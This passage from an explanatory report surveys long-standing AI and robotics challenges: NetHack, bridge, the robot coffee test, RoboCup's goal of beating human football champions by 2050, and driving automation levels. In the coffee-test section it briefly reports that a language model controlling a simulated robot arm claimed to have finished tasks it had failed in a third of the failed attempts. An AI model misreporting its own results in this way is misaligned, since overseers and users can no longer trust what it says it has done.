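An unmet challenge is good evidence of difficulty only if capable people have tried hard to meet it, as they did with NetHack. Facebook built the research environment, the 2021 contest attracted serious teams, and academic groups kept trying afterwards. NetHack probably lasted as long as it did because earlier systems couldn't play it well enough. Kenny's experience supports this, since a handmade harness failed in January and a newer model succeeded in September with hardly any human help.

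However, a hobbyist completed the final step in only three attempts, so a large laboratory could presumably have done it at least as early. For comparison, researchers on Google DeepMind's Minecraft project gave general-purpose agents a standard programming library and let them run for just over a day.

Bridge has had much less attention. Its championship entrants have mostly been small companies and individual programmers, and large laboratories have worked on bidding only occasionally. Noam Brown, who helped create Pluribus, told Fortune in 2022 that bridge was unsolved, but he was not working on it. There is little commercial reason to work on the game, and Mahmood's million pounds has not been on offer for decades.

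Bridge is still difficult for machines. Chess methods depend on both players seeing the whole position, poker methods are designed for play without partners, and GIB's shortcut fails on the guesses that experts handle well. But these problems don't look harder than those that machines have overcome elsewhere. In 2022, for example, Meta's Cicero negotiated in plain English in the board game Diplomacy and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. Since about then, the lack of a machine bridge champion has probably been due more to neglect than to difficulty. A year of serious work by a leading laboratory would test this, and the 36 years without a win are little evidence of how it would turn out.

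### Other games without a machine champion

Apart from robot football, the best-known example is probably StarCraft II, a fast war game that DeepMind announced as a research target in November 2016. DeepMind's program AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players in 2019, but the company then moved on without a formal match against the reigning world champion, and nobody seems to have held one since.

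Two newer challenges have scores but no champion to beat, since people usually play them alone or cooperatively. In Slay the Spire, the player builds a deck of cards while climbing a tower of monsters. Leading models could barely beat the game months earlier, but Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, found that they now win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and at most 20% at the hardest.

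AI has made much less progress on the adventure card game Earthborne Rangers. Epoch AI let Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play part of it up to 30 times and encouraged them to learn from their mistakes. All three stayed far below the expert human score of 20 out of 21 and showed very little sign of improvement from one game to the next. Stronger models have come out since, and the result may not hold for them.

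## The coffee test and trials of robots in unfamiliar homes

Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen is far easier for most people than winning at NetHack or bridge. But as of 6 December 2026, no robot appears to have done the whole task, from arriving at an unfamiliar front door to serving the coffee. Robots have done most of the steps separately, usually in settings prepared for them.

### From Steve Wozniak's remark to a test

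The challenge comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who told the Brazilian technology magazine IDG Now that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". PC World published the interview in English on 19 July 2007, and Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007), a blog post from four days later, quotes it at length. Some accounts date the remark to 2010, when Wozniak apparently repeated the idea in a video for the magazine Fast Company. The 2007 interview is the better starting point, which makes the challenge 19 years old. Counting from 2010, it is 16 years old.

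Robots have already made cups of coffee, so the remark is false if taken literally, but Wozniak went on to describe a harder job. The robot would have to walk to a house, open the door, take a wrong turn, go back, find the kitchen and recognise what might be a coffee machine. Wozniak thought a robot would have to learn all this by watching people, because nobody could program a robot to do it. The blogger disagreed, pointing out that engineers had programmed Deep Blue to play chess. Wozniak was closer to the truth about the method, since the leading household robots learn from human demonstrations.

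Wozniak was making a prediction and not proposing a test. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall turned it into one in October 2009, at a workshop on artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the University of Tennessee. Hall's version appears in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* and has these steps:

1. The robot starts at the door of a typical house or apartment and rings the bell or knocks.
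2. It explains itself to the householder and goes in when invited.
3. It finds the kitchen.
4. It finds the equipment and supplies, which in most homes means a machine, coffee, water and a mug.
5. It makes coffee to the householder's taste.
6. It serves the coffee in another room.

The householder must agree to the test but have no other connection with the team and no special knowledge of robots. The robot may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. Hall thought a ten-year-old with a week's practice in various homes could pass almost anywhere. A robot would need general skills to do the same, because machines, cupboards and containers vary too much for anyone to program every movement in advance.

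Counting from Hall's version, the test is 17 years old. Hall's version is a much better pass criterion than the original remark, but it doesn't specify the number of homes, the time allowed, how good the coffee has to be or whether someone can operate the robot remotely. A fair reading has to exclude remote operators, because a person steering the robot from another building would supply most of the abilities the test is supposed to measure, even if they arguably weren't helping it "physically".

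Later writers changed both the task and its meaning. Hall had described the test as an early hurdle for robots with general intelligence, but Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes it as a sign that AGI has arrived. Interactive Brokers' *The robot coffee test* (2026), reposted from an investment blog, requires a robot to make coffee without mistakes in three unfamiliar places as complex as an ordinary home. Wozniak has also posed an easier version. According to Assembly Magazine, he challenged inventors to build a robot that could walk into his own house and brew a perfect cup. A team could presumably prepare for that one house.

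### Why twelve easy steps make a hard task

Hall's test is hard partly because it is long. Suppose that the robot has to get into the house, find the kitchen, find the machine, find the coffee, find a mug, add water, add coffee, put the mug in place, start the machine, take the mug out, add any milk or sugar, and carry the coffee to another room. That makes twelve steps. If each succeeds 95% of the time, whatever happened before, the chance that all twelve succeed is

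0.95 × 0.95 × … × 0.95 = 0.95¹² ≈ 54%.

At 99% per step, the chance is 0.99¹² ≈ 89%. The last column below applies the same calculation to the three-home version.

| Success per step | All twelve steps in one home | The same in three homes running |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7% | 0.03% |
| 90% | 28% | 2% |
| 95% | 54% | 16% |
| 99% | 89% | 70% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% |

Even at 80% per step, a team that tried ten homes would have about an even chance of filming one complete success.

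The calculation assumes that one failure ends the attempt, which is often too harsh. If a robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time noticed every failure and could retry that step once, its success rate per step would rise to 99.75%, and it would finish all twelve steps 97% of the time. Recovering from mistakes may matter more than avoiding them, although some mistakes, such as breaking a mug, can't be fixed by trying again.

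Current systems are not good at noticing failures. In *Robo-Harness K1*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash control a simulated robot arm using only camera images. In a third of its failed attempts, the model reported that it had finished the task. Systems also can't always correct the errors they notice. With better measuring tools, the model detected that a plate was 6.7 cm out of place, but it ran out of time repeating small corrections that barely moved the arm.

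Planning can fail even when a person does the physical work. In the LessWrong post *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed a person making coffee in a home kitchen. It made three mistakes that it could not have recovered from without human help. The post estimates that the job would take an experienced person about seven minutes. If such mistakes came at random at that rate, the model would finish the job without one about 5% of the time. This was one trial of a 2025 model, and newer models would probably do better.

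### What robots have done so far

No company or laboratory seems to have claimed that its robot fully passed Hall's test. The closest demonstrations each cover one or two parts of it.

| Part of the test | Closest demonstration | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Several research robots have opened doors | Asking a stranger for permission to enter |
| Finding the right room | Hospital delivery robots travel between floors | A building that nobody had mapped |
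| Finding a mug | Edinburgh's robot arm, 2025 | Moving from room to room |
| Working the machine | The humanoid robot Figure 01, 2024 | An unfamiliar machine |
| Serving the coffee | Stanford's PR2 robot, 2013 | Making the coffee |

Serving coffee may be the oldest of these achievements. *Why Teaching a Robot to Fetch a Cup of Coffee Matters* (Ackerman, 2013) describes how a PR2 robot at Stanford fetched coffee by itself. The robot didn't brew the coffee. The Stanford researchers who programmed it called their paper "Replacing the Office Intern".

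Figure 01 learnt to operate a Keurig coffee machine in January 2024 after training on videos of people using one. Such a machine makes the coffee automatically once somebody has put in a pod and pressed a button, so the demonstration left out nearly everything that makes Hall's test difficult, including finding the machine.

The Edinburgh robot came closer on the search. The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* describes an arm with seven joints that follows spoken instructions. To find a mug, it worked out how to open drawers with unfamiliar mechanisms. It then mixed coffee from a jar with water from a kettle in a set ratio, and it could adjust if somebody bumped into it. This is good evidence that a robot can combine language, searching and pouring in one kitchen. But the arm can't walk into a house, and a set ratio doesn't account for the householder's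 taste.

Other trials of robots in unfamiliar homes did not involve coffee. The best evidence comes from the company Physical Intelligence, whose model π0.5 learnt from data collected in about 104 homes. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, reports that the company then tested the model in homes outside that set. The robot put things away, moved clothes into laundry baskets and made beds, nearly matching a comparison model trained in the test homes. It often needed more than one try. A later model, π0.6, folded 50 new items of clothing in a new home.

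These results matter for the coffee test because they show that a robot can cope with rooms and objects it has not seen before. But a mistake with a coffee machine can be harder to fix than a misplaced shirt, because a badly closed machine can flood the counter. Rivière and Denain also list new appliance controls among the problems that nobody has yet solved, so a robot that can tidy any bedroom might still be unable to switch on an unfamiliar espresso machine.

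Figure's later kitchen demonstration has the opposite strengths. Its humanoid moved dishes between the sink, dishwasher and cabinets, added detergent and started the wash. The task was a long sequence with a real appliance, and the robot was only about 40% slower than a person. But it handled only larger items, not forks or knives, and Figure has not shown it working in a new kitchen.

### The "Robot Olympics"

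In 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a set of household challenges that became known as the "Robot Olympics". Holson started from what robots could already do with cameras and simple grippers, then looked for tasks that should need something more, such as a sense of touch. The challenges included unlocking a door with a key and spreading peanut butter.

Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson admits he "wildly underestimated" such robots. To train a robot, a person steered it through a task hundreds of times, and a model learnt to imitate the recordings. Rivière and Denain report that most of the tasks required less than nine hours of recordings.

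"Beat it" is fair in the sense that the robots performed tasks Holson had thought were out of reach, but they did not perform them reliably, with an average success rate of only about 52%. A robot with that rate on every task would complete three in a row about 14% of the time.

The Olympics also tested a different ability from the coffee test. Holson's tasks were hard because they required precise movements. Few movements in coffee-making are as precise as turning a key, but the robot has to make them with equipment it has never used. The Olympics robot turned its key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, so it had probably learnt those particular locks, and the company did not show it opening others. The fast progress on the Olympics therefore suggests that missing hand skills won't hold robots back for long, but it doesn't show that robots can use those skills in an unfamiliar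 home.

### Autonomous work and remote operation

A robot can seem much more capable in a demonstration than it is, because a person may be controlling it. Rivière and Denain therefore count only systems that perceive, decide and act without human control. They rate each task on a five-level scale from "early research stage" to "production deployment". The middle level, "validated in lab", means robots have shown most of the required abilities with reasonable reliability in controlled settings.

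| Household task | Rating, February 2026 | Shown working in new places? |
|---|---|---|
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | Yes |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Yes |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Some parts |
| Taking out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Hardly at all |
| Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | No |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | No |

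The review does not rate coffee-making. By its definitions, Hall's test would probably get the same rating as cleaning a kitchen, because robots have demonstrated several parts of the task but no robot has combined them.

Two of the review's cases show why human help matters. The company 1X showed its humanoid robot Neo watering plants, but apparently not autonomously. Loki Robotics says that its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for over six months, but that many unusual situations required remote operation. Customers may be well served by a robot that needs such help, but it would fail the coffee test, because an unfamiliar house consists largely of unusual situations.

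Nearly all these robots learn partly from people steering them remotely. Hall's rules allow this because they permit any amount of practice beforehand. Human intervention matters only during the test itself.

Robots can be very reliable without help when the job hardly varies. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. If each step of a twelve-step task succeeded at that rate, the whole task would succeed 93% of the time. But napkins vary little, and a coffee robot would need the same reliability in a dozen different skills.

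Speed is less of an obstacle, because Hall set no time limit. Rivière and Denain put household robots at two to ten times slower than people, so a coffee that takes a person seven minutes would take a robot about 14 to 70 minutes, which a householder might find too slow.

### Tests with the models of late 2026

Language models have improved a great deal since that review came out in February, and researchers have started using them to control robots. It is unclear whether a model that plans well can make up for a robot's weak physical skills.

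Li and colleagues' harness, K1, gives a language model tools for taking measurements from the robot's camera images. The model can use them to find the distance to a point, the outline of an object or a suitable grasp, then move the arm and measure again. On 60 simulated tabletop tasks, the tools raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 63.3% to 93.3% and that of Gemini 3.7 Flash from 16.7% to 71.7%. Without them, Gemini had usually identified the right object to move but got its position wrong. K1 also succeeded in eight of nine completed trials with a real arm, but with so few trials, the true success rate could be little more than 50%.

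Work for two arms was less reliable. In another set of simulated tests, Li and colleagues found that Gemini with K1 lifted an object with both arms in 15 of 20 attempts, but passed one from hand to hand in only 1 of 20. It struggled to release the object at the moment the other hand had a secure grip. Making coffee can also take two hands, for example to hold a jar while unscrewing its lid. GPT-6 Astra, which did better on the tabletop tasks, might also do better at two-armed ones.

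Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RobotAgentBench*, tested something closer to the whole problem. They copied a real home into a simulator, then varied its floor plan, furniture and style to make 50 layouts. Their tasks include pouring coffee beans into a machine, and in one variation somebody moves the machine while the robot is pouring. In four longer scenarios, such as hosting guests or preparing dinner, the robot gets no list of tasks and must work out what needs doing.

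The researchers compared robot-control models, which turn camera images directly into movements, with systems in which a coding agent such as GPT-6 Astra plans the work and checks the results. The control models had difficulty determining what to do, even when they could carry out the movements. Adding a coding agent improved results substantially, especially when it could choose between writing its own control programs and using a trained control model. Letting the agent refine its tools over ten rounds and keep the ones that worked also improved results.

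All of them did worse in the real home than in the simulation, although their ranking stayed broadly the same. The 50 layouts are also based on one home, and the researchers created training examples in various layouts. The benchmark is therefore a good test of whether a robot can decide what to do and recover from trouble, but a weaker test of whether it can cope with an unfamiliar home.

### Whether success rates in new homes form a trend

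Published success rates for robots vary widely, but they can all be correct because they describe different tasks. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, cites Stanford's AI Index as finding that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts, and 75% on harder items such as jeans. *Gravis* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports 80.42% success for a model run on real robots without further training.

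A single model shows how much the choice of test matters. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, the model that tidied unfamiliar bedrooms, appears as a comparison in several papers:

| Simulated test | Success rate of π0.5 |
|---|---|
| RoboTwin, in tidy scenes like those it trained on | 70.7% |
| RoboTwin, with scenes varied at random | 46.0% |
| EBench, long and delicate tasks | 41.4% |
| LIBERO-PRO, with objects or tasks changed | 12.8% |

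The highest and lowest figures for the same model differ by 58 percentage points, though the model was trained differently for different tests. If one laboratory reported 13% last year and another reported 71% this year, the whole rise could come from the change of test.

The RoboTwin figures also suggest that a high score in familiar surroundings is weak evidence of how a robot will perform in new ones. The model in Huang and colleagues' paper fell from 87.1% to 63.4% when the scenes varied in ways that its training for the test had not covered. Another model, Fast-WAM, fell from 77.8% to 1.9%.

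Some papers report *task progress* instead of success, which makes comparison harder still. *Pixel* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheeled humanoid built for under $15,000 and reports average progress of 82.0% on one group of three tasks and 78.7% on another. A robot that completed ten of the twelve coffee steps and then dropped the mug would have made 83% progress but failed the task. On EBench, where both measures are available, Huang and colleagues' model scored 76.1 out of 100 for completed stages but finished only 62.5% of the tasks.

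Scores on LIBERO-PRO come closest to showing a trend. Older control models scored 0% on average, and π0.5 scored 12.8%. A newer system called RATs reached 43.8%, and K1 with Gemini reached 77.2%. The increase very probably reflects real progress. But K1 and RATs used depth measurements that the older models didn't have, and the researchers took the earlier results from papers with different procedures. The tasks are also short and take place on a simulated table.

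Nobody seems to have run the same trial in unfamiliar homes year after year, and cost is a likely reason. The blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that testing robots requires either large simulations or real machines, and that somebody has to put everything back after each attempt. Language models can answer thousands of test questions with no physical objects to reset.

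One cheaper approach is to compare robots in pairs. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, from the same blog, describes RoboArena, where volunteers watch two control models attempt a task and judge which did better. The results give each model a rating like a chess player's. The ratings are useful for ranking models, but they would not change if every model improved by the same amount, and they can't show whether even the best model could make a cup of coffee. Some volunteer teams also did not complete the comparisons assigned to them.

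Success in unfamiliar homes has probably risen since 2007, when no robot could have tidied a stranger's bedroom, but the available numbers don't show how quickly. The lack of a claimed pass is still fairly informative, because robot companies often choose coffee for their demonstrations and a genuine pass would be excellent publicity. Bridge, by contrast, may remain unsolved mainly because few people work on it. Most likely, robots still can't do the whole coffee task reliably enough for companies to risk trying it in front of a stranger.

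A convincing trial would need many homes. Even a robot that made coffee at the first attempt in every home would have to visit 29 homes to show with 95% confidence that its true success rate was above 90%. Repeating the trial each year under the same rules would show how performance changed, and early failures would be as useful as an eventual pass.

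## Robot football and the 2050 match against human champions

Robot football has regular trials, which household robotics lacks. RoboCup, an international robotics competition, has held a tournament almost every year since 1997, and its long-term goal is for robots to beat the best human team in the world. As of 6 December 2026, they are still a long way from meeting it. The longest pitches they use are about a fifth of the length of a real one, and a champion humanoid team lost to people in 2025.

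### The goal and its fifty-year horizon

According to RoboCup's *Objective*, fully autonomous humanoid robots should beat the reigning World Cup winners by the middle of the century, in a match under official FIFA rules. People usually take that deadline to mean 2050.

Minoru Asada, Yasuo Kuniyoshi and Hiroaki Kitano launched RoboCup in June 1993 as the Robot J-League, and renamed it after researchers outside Japan asked to join, according to RoboCup's history. In AIhub's *A history of RoboCup with Manuela Veloso* (2026), Veloso, another founder, credits Kitano with the 2050 goal. Kitano later set a second target for 2050, in scientific discovery. Smithsonian Magazine dates the football goal to the first tournament, in Nagoya in 1997, a little over three months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. That makes the challenge 29 years old, though it would be 33 if the 1993 plan already included the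 goal, which is unclear.

RoboCup defended its fifty-year horizon by noting that about fifty years separated the first digital computers from Deep Blue. It also gave fifty years as the time between the Wright brothers' first flight and the Moon landing, but the actual gap was 66 years, from 1903 to 1969. These comparisons are a weak basis for a forecast because RoboCup chose two projects that had already succeeded. Fusion power, which physicists were pursuing by about 1950, would have suggested a longer wait.

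The founders chose football partly because it is hard in ways that chess is not. A chess position stays still while the program thinks, and one program sees the whole board and chooses every move for its side. In football, the ball and the other players keep moving while each robot decides what to do from its own partial view of the field.

### What a full match requires

Current competitions relax nearly every condition of the goal. Most of the 2026 figures below come from *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026), which describes the German team that won RoboCup's Middle Division, for medium-sized robots.

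| | Match against the champions | Humanoid matches in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | About 105 by 70 m | 9 by 6 m to 22 by 14 m |
| Players per side | 11 | 3 or 5, and 11 in two demonstrations |
| Playing time | 90 minutes | Usually 20 or 30 minutes |
| Top speed | Over 30 km/h | About 7 km/h for B-Human |
| Balls in the air | Common | B-Human can't track them yet |
| Physical contact | With people | With other robots |
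| Sensing and control | On board | On board, plus radio between teammates |

Robots come closest to meeting the goal on autonomy. The Beijing News's *机器人运动会探营* (2026) reports that the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing ban remote control and outside computing, and allow officials to inspect a robot's logs. But RoboCup lets each team send 12,000 radio messages per match, or ten a second over 20 minutes, while human players have to shout or wave.

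Robot football also still lacks some of the laws of the game. RoboCup Humanoid League's *Roadmap from 2022 to 2050* (2022) calls offside the most challenging rule still to come, because robots would need to know their own and their opponents' positions accurately. As a smaller step, RoboCup's *HSL Rules Draft Update* (2026) requires robots to listen for the referee's whistle at kick-offs and penalties. Robots that miss it get a radio signal ten seconds later.

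### Results in 2025 and 2026

At RoboCup 2025 in Brazil, adult-size teams had three robots each, up from two. Tsinghua University's Hephaestus beat China Agricultural University's Mountain & Sea 5–3 in the final, according to Global Times' *Chinese teams make historic breakthrough at RoboCup Humanoid League* (2025). In Robohub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* (2026), RoboCup trustee Alessandra Rossi says she played on the human team that then beat the winning robots, which she found "surprisingly fast".

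RoboCup reorganised its humanoid contests for 2026 into three divisions by size. Teams can now buy capable robots instead of building them, which has brought in many newcomers. The Next Web's *Robots swept RoboCup 2026, and they’re coming for the human World Cup* (2026) reports 59 humanoid teams, 38 of them using robots from the Beijing company Booster Robotics.

| 2026 competition | Players per side | Final |
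|---|---|---|
| RoboCup, Large Division | 3 | Hephaestus won 6–2 |
| RoboCup, Middle Division | 3 or 5 | B-Human 6–0 HTWK Robots |
| RoboCup Asia-Pacific Beijing Masters | 5 | B-Human 9–0 HTWK Robots |
| World Humanoid Robot Games, medium size | 5 | B-Human 13–3 HTWK Robots |

B-Human, which the German research centre DFKI jointly runs, scored 73 goals at RoboCup and conceded three. DFKI's *Germany’s Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen’s Robots Are World Champions* (2026) notes that every team in the division used the same type of robot, so software must account for most of the difference. These scores compare B-Human only with other robots, so they don't show how far it is behind people.

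On 5 July 2026, B-Human beat HTWK Robots 4–0 in the first eleven-a-side match between humanoid robot teams. RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) calls it a "full 11 vs. 11 full-sized soccer game". This description is generous, because the match lasted one half on a 22-metre pitch, and B-Human's robots belong to a class that the Beijing games limit to 125 cm and 25 kg.

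Robots still make basic mistakes in ordinary play. *UT Austin Villa Finishes Strong at RoboCup 2026* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the University of Texas team finished fourth of 22, even though its robots repeatedly tried to pass free kicks to teammates that were not on the field. Its strikers also took so long to line up shots that defenders had time to block them. Three a side remains a common format, and humanoids played it again on 18 October at a Chinese RoboCup contest in Hangzhou, according to CRI's *Humanoidni roboti odmerili snage u fudbalskom duelu* (2026).

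People have also played against RoboCup's wheeled robots every year. *The human in the loop* (Rossi, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that the robots first scored in 2014 but had never won. The human team consists of RoboCup trustees, most of whom are presumably not expert footballers.

### How robots learn to move

Older walking methods calculate the point where the ground's push on the robot is centred and keep that point under the feet. This works on flat ground, but Rossi and colleagues found that robots using it could not run, jump or stand up. A robot controlled using explicit models of its mechanics still won the adult-size competition in 2024. *A Hierarchical, Model-Based System for High-Performance Humanoid Soccer* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes this robot, which had a light body, powerful motors and feet designed for kicking in mid-stride.

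By 2026, every team in the Middle Division used movements trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program improves by trial and error. This training produces a *policy*, usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. Developers train it in simulation, where a robot can fall thousands of times without breaking. They usually vary the simulated friction, masses and delays so the policy still works when the real robot differs from the simulated one.

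B-Human trained separate policies for walking, kicking and getting up, while many of its rivals used the manufacturer's policies. A robot that can't get up needs a person nearby. Adult-size teams used to have a handler walk behind each robot to catch it, but had stopped by 2025.

The company Skild AI has tried to teach its robots how to play football as well as how to move. The robots practised drills based on human motion and then played over 140 years of simulated football against copies of themselves, according to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026). Nobody seems to have tested them against a leading RoboCup team.

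### How a team of robots shares out the work

B-Human's teamwork, by contrast, consists largely of hand-written rules. The robots first choose a formation by majority vote, based on where the ball has been and how many players are available. Each robot then works out who should take which position.

The program minimises the longest walk that any robot has to make, then the second longest, and so on. Suppose one way of placing two robots requires walks of 1 m and 5 m, and the other requires 3 m and 4 m. The first has the lower total, but the second gets both robots into place sooner. To find the best arrangement efficiently, the program ranks all four distances from shortest to longest and replaces them with 1, 2, 4 and 8. The first arrangement then adds up to 1 + 8 = 9 and the second to 2 + 4 = 6. Each number exceeds the sum of all smaller ones, so the arrangement with the lowest total always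 avoids the longest walk if possible.

This matters for a team of eleven because ten outfield players can fill ten positions in 3,628,800 ways. Checking every arrangement took about 150 milliseconds on a desktop computer, but the robots update their decisions every 17 milliseconds. A standard algorithm applied to the new numbers is about 7,000 times faster than checking them all.

One robot goes for the ball while the others keep their formation, which leaves space for passing. To evaluate a pass, the program multiplies the chance that it arrives by the chance that the receiver scores. A pass with a 70% chance of arriving, to a robot with a 50% chance of scoring, has a 35% chance of leading to a goal, which is better than a direct shot with a 30% chance.

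These methods extend easily to eleven players, so coordination probably isn't the main obstacle to a full-sized match between robots. Human opponents would be harder, since they can learn a team's habits during a match and exploit them.

### Which measures have risen

Pitch length has risen most clearly. The longest pitch for humanoids was 9 m in 2014, 14 m in 2019 and 22 m in 2026. It will reach only about 48 m by 2050 if it keeps growing by the same number of metres per year, but 105 m in about 2047 if it keeps growing by the same percentage. Three data points are too few to choose between these projections. Pitch length is also an indirect measure of ability, because committees set it and must consider cost and hall size.

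The number of players has risen too. The largest robots played one against one until 2019, then two against two for several years, and three or five a side by 2026. But team size depends heavily on robot size. RoboCup's *SPL Rules 2025* (2025) already allowed five or seven a side for the small NAO robots, so B-Human's regular matches had fewer players after it switched to bigger robots.

RoboCup matches had two 10-minute halves in 2014 and usually still do, although the Beijing games had 15-minute halves.

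Speed would be the best of these measures if somebody recorded it consistently. The 2022 roadmap proposed measuring the greatest distance a robot covers in five seconds of a match, but yearly figures don't seem to exist. B-Human's 2 m/s is a large improvement, since the same roadmap called for a bigger pitch for the smaller robots once they exceeded 0.45 m/s.

### Why running records are weak evidence of skill

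The Next Web mentions that humanoids have beaten a human half-marathon record. The human record is about 57 minutes, an average of more than 6 m/s, so the racing robots were at least three times as fast as B-Human's footballers.

A road race mostly rewards an efficient, steady stride along a known route, while a footballer has to stop, turn, watch the ball and stay upright when bumped. A robot built for one may be poor at the other. B-Human's robots turn at up to 120 degrees a second, so they need at least 1.5 seconds to turn around. A person sprinting at 8 m/s covers 12 m in that time.

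Xinhua's *科技盛会上的人形机器人“世界杯”* (2026) reports that at a robot penalty contest in Shanghai in June 2026, one shot rolled towards the referee and some robots tripped over the ball. Li Lei, who runs a robotics company, said there that robots might match professionals at a single kick, but that a match requires countless decisions and is much harder.

### The organisers' ladder

RoboCup is working toward this distant goal through a series of smaller ones, which it compares to the Mercury and Gemini flights before Apollo. RoboCup Humanoid League's *Humanoid League Proposed Roadmap* (2014) set dates for these smaller goals: a 20-metre pitch in 2020, a 30-metre pitch in 2025, competitive games against amateurs in 2030 and full FIFA rules in 2040. Robots apparently did not reach the 20-metre pitch until 2026, six years late.

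The league dropped the dates because progress came in breakthroughs that nobody could schedule. The 2022 draft instead enlarges the pitch once at least three teams can cross the current one in 20 seconds and kick the ball half its length. For the largest robots, the steps are:

| New pitch | Players per side | Speed required | Kick required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 × 14 m | 3 | 0.7 m/s | 7 m |
| 32 × 21 m | 4 | 1.05 m/s | 10.5 m |
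| 43 × 32 m | 6 | 1.6 m/s | 16 m |
| 65 × 43 m | 8 | 2.15 m/s | 21.5 m |
| 105 × 70 m | 11 | 3.25 m/s | 32.5 m |

This is a better plan than the dated one, because it gives teams a reachable target and keeps the matches worth watching. B-Human's smaller robots already exceed the first three speeds. But every enlargement needs two years' notice, so the last four enlargements would take at least eight years if the league made them one at a time. The final speed is only 11.7 km/h, a comfortable run for a fit person, so robots could complete every step and still lose heavily to a decent amateur side. The merged league plans a new roadmap, which may change these steps.

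### Whether bodies and safety will decide the date

The strongest reasons for doubting the 2050 date come from RoboCup's own researchers. Rossi and colleagues judged in 2024 that motors were still far from matching human muscle, and that even small robots risked permanent damage when they fell. In a survey, RoboCup participants ranked locomotion as both the most important and the most difficult research area. The half-marathon result has since weakened the argument about speed, but has little bearing on concerns about collisions.

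Rossi and colleagues consider a 40 kg wheeled robot that hits a person at 4 m/s and stops within a hundredth of a second. The average force is

40 kg × 4 m/s ÷ 0.01 s = 16,000 newtons,

about the weight of a 1.6-tonne car. Padding that stretched the impact to a tenth of a second would cut the force to 1,600 newtons. But an 80 kg humanoid running at 8 m/s would have four times the momentum, and it could also fall on somebody. An industrial robot can stop when it detects a person, but a robot that stops in mid-stride may fall over.

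The Next Web argues that the hard problem is now the robot's "brain" rather than its body. That is plausible for matches between robots, since teams with identical machines get such different results, but less convincing for a match against people. Better software can help a robot avoid collisions, but footballers collide on purpose, and a robot that always gave way would keep losing the ball. Rossi and colleagues suspect that there may be no way to make a robot both safe to play against and good enough to win.

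The rules need work too, because FIFA's laws were written for people and don't limit a player's shape or strength. A robot as wide as the goal would never concede, but it wouldn't be playing good football. Peter Stone, Michael Quinlan and Todd Hester therefore proposed in 2010 that robots should be no faster, stronger or more precise than a human could be, and should communicate only through sounds that people can hear.

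The world champions would also have to agree to play. Their clubs are unlikely to risk expensive players against 80 kg machines until humanoids have played amateurs safely for years. Humanoids have barely started playing those matches, which may determine the date of the champions' match more than the robots' skill does.

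## Driving without a human in all conditions

As of 6 December 2026, no car can drive itself everywhere and in all the weather that a person could manage. IIHS stated in July that such vehicles "do not yet exist", and nobody seems to have produced one since. Driverless taxis do share the roads with human drivers every day in more than a dozen American cities.

### The six levels of driving automation

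*J3016* (2021), the current standard from the vehicle industry standards body SAE International, sorts driving automation systems into six levels by which jobs they take over from the driver.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Dealing with failures | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | – |
| 1 | Shared | Person | Person | Limited |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | Limited |
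| 3 | System | System | Person, when asked | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Level 4 and Level 5 differ only in the last column. At Level 4, the company chooses the operating domain and can leave out conditions that its cars handle badly. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have counted as Level 4 for decades. A Level 5 car has to drive anywhere in its region of the world, at any hour, whenever a car can be "reasonably operated by a typically skilled human driver". It may stop for a white-out, glare ice or a flooded road, because a person would have to stop too.

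The levels are a poor criterion for success because they describe what the manufacturer intended the system to do. According to the standard, no set of tests can conclusively establish a system's level, and a car designed for Level 5 doesn't automatically lose the label when it meets a road it can't handle.

A system's automation level also doesn't indicate how safe it is. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a test track. The system showed only 6 of 14 basic driving abilities and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers.

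### Three possible starting dates

The computer scientist John McCarthy described an "automatic chauffeur" in *Computer Controlled Cars*, an essay from about 1969. The car would see through television cameras and need no changes to existing roads. Passengers would type in a destination, and they could be children, drunk or blind. The challenge is about 57 years old if counted from 1969. It would be 55 if counted from August 1971, the file date of a copy in the Stanford AI laboratory's archive, McCarthy (1971).

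DARPA's races are a second possible starting point for this challenge. No vehicle finished the first desert race in March 2004, but vehicles completed the second in 2005, and six finished a mock city course with traffic in November 2007. The challenge is 22 years old counting from the first race and 19 counting from the last. But vehicles met the races' goals, which did not include driving everywhere in all weather.

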